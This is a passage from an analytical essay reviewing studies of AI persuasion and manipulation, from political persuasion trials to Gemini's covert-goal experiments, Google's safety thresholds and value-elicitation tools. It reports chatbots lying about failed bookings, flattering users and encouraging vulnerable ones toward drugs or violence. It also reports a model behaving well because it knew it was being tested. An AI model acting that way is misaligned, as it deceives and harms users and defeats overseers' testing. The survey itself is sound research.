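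A system that had done value research on someone would begin a conversation already knowing much of what o3 failed to ask about. So would any other system that received the findings, even if people had done all the research. Having only people do the research would therefore offer little protection unless they also kept the results away from persuasive systems.

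## What made AI persuasive in large trials

Findings about what someone wants would make an AI more persuasive only to the extent that persuasion depends on knowing the listener. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has worked with university partners to run the largest experiments on this question. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions.

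### What each lever added

Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average chat lasted nine minutes and moved people by 9.4 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

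The team compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to increase its size, measured by the computing power used to train it. Another was to add a reward model, which here predicted changes of opinion instead of approval. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations, then had the persuading model draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. They also tried eight prompts for different strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. For personalisation, they gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age, education and party.

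| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later release of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row is a projection from the trend across models. The second row compares two releases that differ only in what OpenAI did after the initial training. Personalisation had a real effect, but no version of it added more than one point.

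Knowledge of people still mattered. The reward model is also a model of people, and the researchers used it much as Li and Yin used theirs. It raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least level with that of the earlier release of GPT-4o. But the reward model had mostly learned about people in general, and supplying facts about the person in the chat added less than a point.

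### Facts, true and false

Models were most persuasive when prompted to focus on facts and evidence. Two prompts that drew on psychology did worse than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Asking more questions would have helped o3 in MindGames, but models in these debates did worse when instructed to listen first. They had at most ten turns, so the questions probably left less room for arguments.

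Across the eight prompts, each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The researchers varied the instructions, not the claims themselves, so something else about fact-filled messages could be responsible. Related election experiments give more direct evidence. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

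The reward model only partly fits this pattern. It added 1.15 claims to the average conversation with an open model, which at 0.3 points per claim would explain about a third of a point of the measured 2.3-point gain. Most of what it had learned about persuading people was therefore probably something other than adding claims, perhaps which claims to make or how to word them.

When models made more factual claims, they also made more errors. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. But when the later release of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, it made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every factor set for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or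 26.1 if they disagreed at first, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product of making more claims, since a model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

False claims matter more to persuasion when the true arguments mostly favor one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but an instruction to give only accurate information made them much worse at raising it. This is probably because a false conspiracy theory has few true arguments in its favor, whereas a tax reform has plenty on both sides. The question of what Nora really wants is more like the tax reform, so a rule against false statements would restrain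 a system that studies values much less than it restrained these models.

### Experts against a slowed AI

Good human persuaders presumably understand people, so comparing them with AI is another way to test how much that understanding helps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten British policy questions. Some of the human persuaders had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, and others had debated at world championships. Another 19 were professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They had time to prepare and competed for large cash bonuses. Nobody told the participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

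The AI systems, which were told to supply information, moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. Human debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI systems did, and canvassers, in a separate experiment, moved them 5.9 points less. In 71% of the conversations led by humans, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the other human-led ones.

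The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also limited the length of the AI's messages and delayed its replies to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Points behind the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
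| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

Coached debaters were about as persuasive as the slowed AI. Slowing the AI had cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and after controlling for it, AI and people did not differ significantly. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

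This is good evidence that quantity matters, but the test changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects. People who chatted with the slowed AI also felt less understood, although the largest drops were in how much they thought they had learned and how strong they found the arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look impressive. A long list is also more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing, in which case quantity makes up for not knowing the listener. Suppose that one claim in twenty would convince a given person. The chance of including at least one such claim is then

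1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46 with 12 claims, and 1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 0.85 with 37

A persuader who knew someone well enough to pick the right claim would need only that claim. If this explanation is correct, a deep model of people would help most where there is room for only a few words, such as in a notification or the summary at the top of a report.

In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, over three times the increase. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had tested that strategy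 in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), where they also found that conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action, so facts may change opinions more than behaviour.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also gave the donors a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and found no remaining difference in how much they donated.

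### Messages fitted to a personality

Other researchers have found more benefit in knowing the listener. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used very short prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet". In the first study, 120 people compared adverts written for opposite ends of a personality trait. Each standard deviation of extraversion went with a 0.40 standard deviation stronger preference for the advert for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had none. In a repeat with 471 people, the effects were smaller (0.16 to 0.29), and agreeableness again had none.

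Some of those 471 people knew that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities. This didn't significantly weaken the effect, so disclosing the method may offer little protection. Matz and colleagues report that, across four studies with 1,788 participants, personalised messages had more influence than non-personalised ones on subjects from sneakers to climate policy.

In the first studies by Matz and colleagues, people compared an advert written for their own personality type with one written for the opposite type. If an advert for introverts puts extraverts off, extraverts will prefer the one tailored to them even if it is no better than an ordinary advert. They rated which advert was more effective, and that rating is easier to shift than an opinion on immigration or tax. The 2025 political trials instead compared conversations with and without personal facts and measured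 how far people changed their minds.

An earlier experiment used a different kind of personal information. Hackenburg and Margetts had a language model tailor political messages to ten demographic attributes and found no gain. Teeny and Matz objected that this was to be expected, because simple demographics are no substitute for rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that attributes such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information, but they agreed that richer data might produce an effect. The 2025 trials partly tested this by including people's own reasons for their views, and the gain was still less than half a point.

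### Is a shallow profile a fair test?

Personalisation can only work if people respond differently to the same message and the profile is good enough to predict who will respond to what. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first condition is disputed. A small gain from personalisation could mean that either condition failed.

A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose there are two kinds of listener in equal numbers, and two messages. The right message moves a listener by 8.5 + *h* points and the wrong one by 8.5 − *h*. A sender who can't tell the listeners apart averages 8.5, which was the effect without personalisation in the 2025 trials. If a profile identifies the listener's kind correctly with probability *q*, the average becomes

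*q*(8.5 + *h*) + (1 − *q*)(8.5 − *h*) = 8.5 + (2*q* − 1)*h*

The measured gain of 0.43 points could come from a perfect profile if people hardly differ (*h* = 0.43), or from a profile barely better than a coin toss if they differ much more (*q* = 0.55, *h* = 4.3). In the first case, a persuader would gain nothing from studying the listener further, while in the second, a perfect model of the listener would make a conversation 50% more persuasive.

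Anyone worried about delegation can fairly object that shallow profiles are a poor test of deep models, since a person's age, party and few sentences of explanation reveal little about what they fear or regret. But for political opinions, the results lean towards the first case. Three methods of personalisation gave similarly small gains, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as support for theories in which people respond much alike. The experienced canvassers, who could read and answer each listener, did worse than an AI with a stock of facts.

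The objection is stronger outside politics. A debate about pensions can change people's minds because many of the facts are new to them. Nora already knows everything relevant about cake, and her choice depends on how soon she could have it. Value research would produce a lot of knowledge about temptation and timing, and none of these trials measured how useful that knowledge would be to a persuader. For political argument, though, the trials do weaken the inference from knowing people's errors to knowing which messages will persuade them.

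### Arguments that nobody asked for

Participants in all these conversations were there to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

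Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues more broadly that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world.

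The result suggests that a persuader's channel of influence matters at least as much as its skill. But it does not show that covert influence is always weak, because the chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. An AI has a much better opportunity when someone asks it for help with the question at issue.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers and made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. They didn't know that a coin toss had decided which option each agent would favour. The agents had to argue persuasively without distorting the data. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and those who had started with the opposite view switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation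 more their own than the agent's. Anthropic made the agents' preferences strong for the experiment, so everyday influence may be weaker.

This is much closer to delegated value research than a chat about politics is, because research on values also involves choices between defensible methods and its readers have asked for the answer. Knowing that an adviser has an interest in their decision may not help them either. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot promoting the worse of two index funds reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

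### Friends, private records and vulnerable people

In the 2026 trials, persuaders and listeners were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that repeated conversations with an AI might sustain or compound its influence. The eight-week experiment partly covers repetition, but a chatbot that occasionally argues about one policy is very different from a companion someone has confided in for years.

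Chatbots that remember their users already collect some of the private information that the trials lacked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own accounts with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This effect is small and more likely to confirm people's views than to change them. But persuasion wasn't ChatGPT's objective, so the audit doesn't show how much the same memory would help a system with that objective. ChatGPT's memory also holds only what people have typed, which is far less than the system built by Zhao and colleagues could observe.

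Averages can also hide harm to a few people. An average shift of one point could come from everyone moving one point, or from one person in fifty moving fifty points. The participants were mostly paid volunteers discussing public policy. Someone who is lonely, grieving or in debt may respond very differently to an AI that has learned what they most want to hear.

None of the trials tested a system trained to model human motivation in any depth. A developer building such a system to persuade people would want records of what people read and how they responded, preferably from the same people over a long time. The UK AI Security Institute does not let the researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them, labelled with their persuasive effect, to train a more persuasive model. Companies that run popular chatbots hold far more conversations than the institute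 does, and can see what their users do next.

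## Whether a model that can manipulate does so

In the persuasion trials, researchers told models to persuade people and measured how far opinions moved. These trials test efficacy but give little idea of propensity, which is how often a model resorts to manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

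### One choice under three conditions

Participants began by marking their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two supplements, such as a slower sleeping tablet with few side effects and one that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy the next morning.

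The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had a covert goal, such as getting the person to prefer the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the second, it had the covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. People in both groups chatted with it for at least five exchanges. Instead of chatting, the third group read six information cards, which also favoured one side.

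Afterwards, participants marked their view again. A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the direction of the goal, and as strengthened if someone who already leaned that way, or was neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could also act on their view in two ways. One cost no money, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other was to use part of a bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen fund or pay for a trial of the supplement.

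Propensity was the share of Gemini's replies in the policy studies that contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques. A language model checked the replies for appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, turning people against an out-group, making people doubt those around them, and making people doubt their own perception.

### What people believed and did afterwards

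The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome. The figures for flipped beliefs include only people who initially held the opposite belief.

| Domain | Outcome | Goal and manipulative techniques | Covert goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
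| Finance | Flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the odds of a flipped belief were 3.44 times those for the cards in finance, 2.10 times in policy and 1.42 times in health. When it was given only the covert goal, the ratios were 3.05, 1.83 and 0.79, but the health ratio was not significantly different from 1. The chats significantly increased petition signing on policy and investment in finance, but not donations or any action on health.

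Gemini may have done badly in health because its safety training made it cautious there and it kept repeating the information in its instructions. When Gemini was given only the covert goal, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.3 on policy. The health cards were also harder to beat, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

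Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the United States and the United Kingdom differed in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. But these comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards, so people in India may have been more willing to sign and pay regardless of what Gemini wrote.

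The study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot without a covert goal. The difference between the chat and card groups therefore combines the effects of conversation, good arguments and manipulation. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy.

### More manipulation without more success

Gemini used at least one of the eight techniques in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The model knew just as much about people in both conditions, so this is good evidence that propensity can change a great deal without a change in knowledge. In a further test with simulated participants, the rates were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% in a control condition. Most of the manipulation in the condition with only a covert goal therefore probably came from having that goal.

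However, using the techniques over three times as often made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes in the policy studies. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. A model might well appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure.

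The finding may also not hold outside policy, because the researchers counted techniques only in the policy studies. In health, 55% of people flipped when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it didn't. In finance, the instructions made people significantly more likely to strengthen their beliefs. Manipulation may help with some subjects, but without a count of the techniques in those chats, it is hard to know what made the difference.

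Still, the policy result suggests that avoiding manipulative techniques isn't enough to make a system safe. With a covert goal, Gemini moved people about as far using few such techniques as it did using many. Participants also hardly noticed the difference, rating the balance of its arguments at 3.7 out of 5 without the instructions and 3.5 with them. An AI that studied values could avoid guilt, fear and false urgency and still lead its readers to a conclusion it favoured. To prevent that, its developers would have to control its goal as well as the techniques it uses.

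### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes when the company considers a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. In the current version, 3.1, a model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

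Gemini 3 Pro did not reach this threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which used the previous version of the framework, found that the model was more effective at manipulating people than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model also stayed below the lower threshold at which Google would look more closely. The nine studies describe the methods behind that assessment and add the figures for propensity.

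Only the efficacy figures bear directly on the threshold, because Google defines it by what a model can do. How often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't count, so a model that could do it very well would reach the threshold even if it never did. The policy studies partly support this choice, since the number of manipulative techniques a model used was a poor guide to how much it swayed people. But the efficacy figures don't show how close Gemini came to severe harm. An odds ratio of 3.44 for an imaginary investment is hard to convert into real-world harm, and Google's definition gives no figure for a substantial change. An efficacy test may also classify a persuasive but honest model as manipulative.

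Google's framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm done by people who use the model. When a model reaches a misuse level, Google considers factors such as the strength of its safeguards, the scale of the release, what other public models can do and how often similar misuse has happened. The listed factors don't include the model's own propensities. That is reasonable, because someone running an influence campaign will instruct the model to manipulate and try to get around any reluctance.

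Google does consider a model's propensities when the danger comes from the model itself. A separate threshold covers models that are good enough at evading oversight and understanding their situation that they might significantly undermine human control. Google can still accept the risk from such a model if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. An AI that manipulated its own overseers would fall under this threshold, but the threshold doesn't include skill at influencing people among its criteria.

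This matters for delegation because value research could happen entirely inside a company. For models that reach a misuse level, Google requires safeguards on use only when it releases them externally. A model that was highly skilled at manipulation and worked as an in-house researcher would still have to be stored securely, but this part of the framework would not require anyone to restrict what it wrote to its colleagues.

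Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, is a much stronger model. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of its safety tests. The tests could not rule out that the model was approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons information, and stealth and situational awareness, but the summary did not list manipulation among these.

### Learning whom to manipulate

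The experimenters gave Gemini its covert goal, but training can produce a similar result without anybody intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta whose safety training had made it almost entirely well behaved.

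The chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies something like a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then shifted the chatbot toward the kinds of replies these users liked and away from those they disliked. The researchers repeated this with the updated chatbot until approval stopped rising.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences. In political conversations it agreed with users' opinions,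 however extreme, and in therapy-like conversations it encouraged drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so they tried a version in which only 2% of users rewarded it. These users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% in their harmful plans and to give everyone else proper advice.

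A simple example shows why training favours this. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice wins approval 98% of the time, and one that encourages everyone wins it 2% of the time. Only a chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of can reach 100%. The gain over giving everyone sound advice is only two percentage points, but that is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

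The researchers didn't have to teach the chatbot what a dependent person sounds like, because it had probably already learned that from human writing. The thumbs-up feedback then rewarded it for using that knowledge. The chatbot still targeted vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible, so it could identify them from other clues. The same understanding of people that would help a good therapist be careful with a dependent patient helped the chatbot find users who would reward bad advice.

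### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly decreased. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did improve, which made it look safer than it was.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter they tried was best in every setting. It backfired in the booking conversations, where the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings, which users would have discovered eventually, and learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault. In therapy and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn to behave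 badly from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests also missed much of the damage. Training often left scores for flattery and toxicity unchanged even when every user rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users did, the scores matched the original chatbot's. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations with such a chatbot would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. A public test might not include any users like them, and then adding more questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Outside testers usually can't look through the training conversations, as the developer can.

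When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people. They don't conclude that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

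The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. A simulated user who gives a thumbs up for encouragement to take drugs may not behave like any real patient, although the 2% result means that only a few such people need to exist. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion. Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse, which the researchers attribute to the limits of their training method.

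Williams and colleagues also drew support from the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, which is now in doubt because of the bugs in its code, but other evidence has strengthened the case. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The experiments on o3 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues also support the case. The incentive is now known to be real, though none of this evidence shows a commercial model singling out vulnerable users.

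Paid raters are safer than users in one respect, because a model normally has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Value research could remove this protection if the people who judge the findings are also among those the system has studied, since the system would then have some information about each judge.

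### Can good dispositions make knowledge harmless?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including new ones. Defenders of delegation can argue that a system with good dispositions could know everything about human weakness and still be as safe as a conscientious therapist. Some evidence supports part of this argument. Gemini used manipulative techniques far less often when nobody told it to. The Llama chatbot was almost harmless before the researchers trained it on approval, although it presumably knew nearly as much about people then as afterwards.

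Developers can also improve a model's dispositions as its capabilities grow. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon, a model for software engineering and security, attempted to cheat on 0.4% of the tasks in one coding test and never succeeded. It also reports an almost 80% fall in alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with Carbon's instructions during work with Google's own teams. Carbon is more capable than its predecessors, but in this case it did not behave worse. However, cheating at code is easier to detect than manipulating a reader, because a program can check whether the code works.

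Progress on persuasion has been less even. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that four leading models tested in August 2025 attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. In later releases, GPT and Claude models improved and Gemini models got worse. A good result therefore applies only to the version tested, and each new version needs testing.

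Even for a single version, showing that a rare behaviour is absent takes a great deal of testing. Suppose a model manipulates nobody in 10,000 test conversations. If its true rate were 3 in 10,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. The test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate that would mean 300,000 cases in a billion conversations. This calculation also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and in the standard tests of the Llama chatbot they did not.

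A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon shows much more awareness of being tested than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one case, Argon reasoned that it must not carry out a certain hack because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. A model that behaves well only to avoid exposure might act differently if it concluded that nobody would find out. Google does monitor its models' reasoning, and says it avoids training directly against the monitors so that the reasoning stays informative. Even so, a good test result is harder to interpret when the model is more capable, because it is better at working out what the testers want to see.

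Training pressure is a separate problem. The Llama chatbot had good dispositions by ordinary standards, but a few rounds of training for approval overcame them. A value-research system could come under similar pressure if its developers kept the versions whose reports readers found most convincing, even without thumbs-up ratings. The developers could avoid some of this by not rewarding approval, but they still need some way to judge the system's work, and independent audits are seldom available in value research.

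A therapist's good character, like a model's, is hard to test directly, so patients rely partly on the therapist's long record with other patients and on the therapist being much the same person next month. A model has a record too, but another round of training can change its behavior while leaving its knowledge of people intact. Patients can also rely on rules that limit what a therapist may do, and developers could place comparable limits on an AI.

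## Language models that ask people what they value

Language models already do part of the research into what people value. They interview people, put their answers into words and help decide which answers prevail. Two systems from 2024, the moral graph and the Habermas Machine, ran on models that are now obsolete, but their designers described every step. Newer projects have interviewed far more people.

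### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted a record of people's values that developers could train a language model on. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. When you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you check that it is open for practical reasons, but wanting it to be quiet enough for a real conversation reflects something you value. They ask people about such criteria instead of inferring them from behaviour, as someone would have to do with Nora's cake. Their method still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because somebody has to decide which criteria count as values.

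Each participant first chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third was about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

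GPT-4 used the answers to write a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide users towards their passions as things ChatGPT should look for. Before showing anyone a new card, the system searched for an existing one that seemed to express the same value. If it found one, it showed that card instead.

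To compare values, each participant then read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether the character had become wiser. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real aim was personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more powerful way to reach it. By "wiser", the researchers mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that the character had become wiser, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new.

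The moral graph is the resulting map of values and arrows. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. It gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to.

In a trial with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, 97% of participants arrived at a card. The median participant took 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair.

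Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the method would find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people voted, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%) produced that value.

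### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for statements that a whole group can accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

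Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. A language model then drafted 16 group statements, and a second, much smaller model predicted how each person would rank them. The program used these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and kept the winning statement. It repeated this several times to give people a few statements to rank for themselves. They then critiqued the top-ranked statement, and the program produced revised versions.

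The second model is a human model, because it predicts from someone's paragraph what that person will endorse. It gives each draft a score *r* for each person, and training fits the scores so that

probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A gap of 1 between two scores therefore means a 73% chance of preferring the higher one.

The researchers improved both models over repeated rounds. In each round, groups wrote opinions and judged the machine's statements. The researchers then trained the drafting model on the statements people rated highly and the predictor on people's rankings, and used the improved models with new groups. The drafting model's training data came from 2,473 people discussing 1,630 questions.

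| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Machine's statement against one by a human mediator | People preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the first one | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Agreement within groups that used the machine | Rose by about 8 points |
| Agreement within groups that only read one another's opinions | No significant change |
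| Influence of minority opinions, which made up 29% of the total | 29% in first statements, 36% in revised ones |

The human mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the first result doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator. The machine's statements were also longer than theirs, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length.

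Agreement here means the gap between the percentages of people on each side. A rise from 60 to 68 points, for example, means a group went from an 80–20 split to 84–16, so about four people in a hundred changed sides. The share of unanimous groups rose more, from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments.

In a press report included in Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024), Tessler said that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". The researchers did reward the model for winning people's endorsement, not for changing their minds. But people's views still moved, and they moved more when people endorsed the final statement more strongly. People also converged when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so any well-chosen summary may have this effect.

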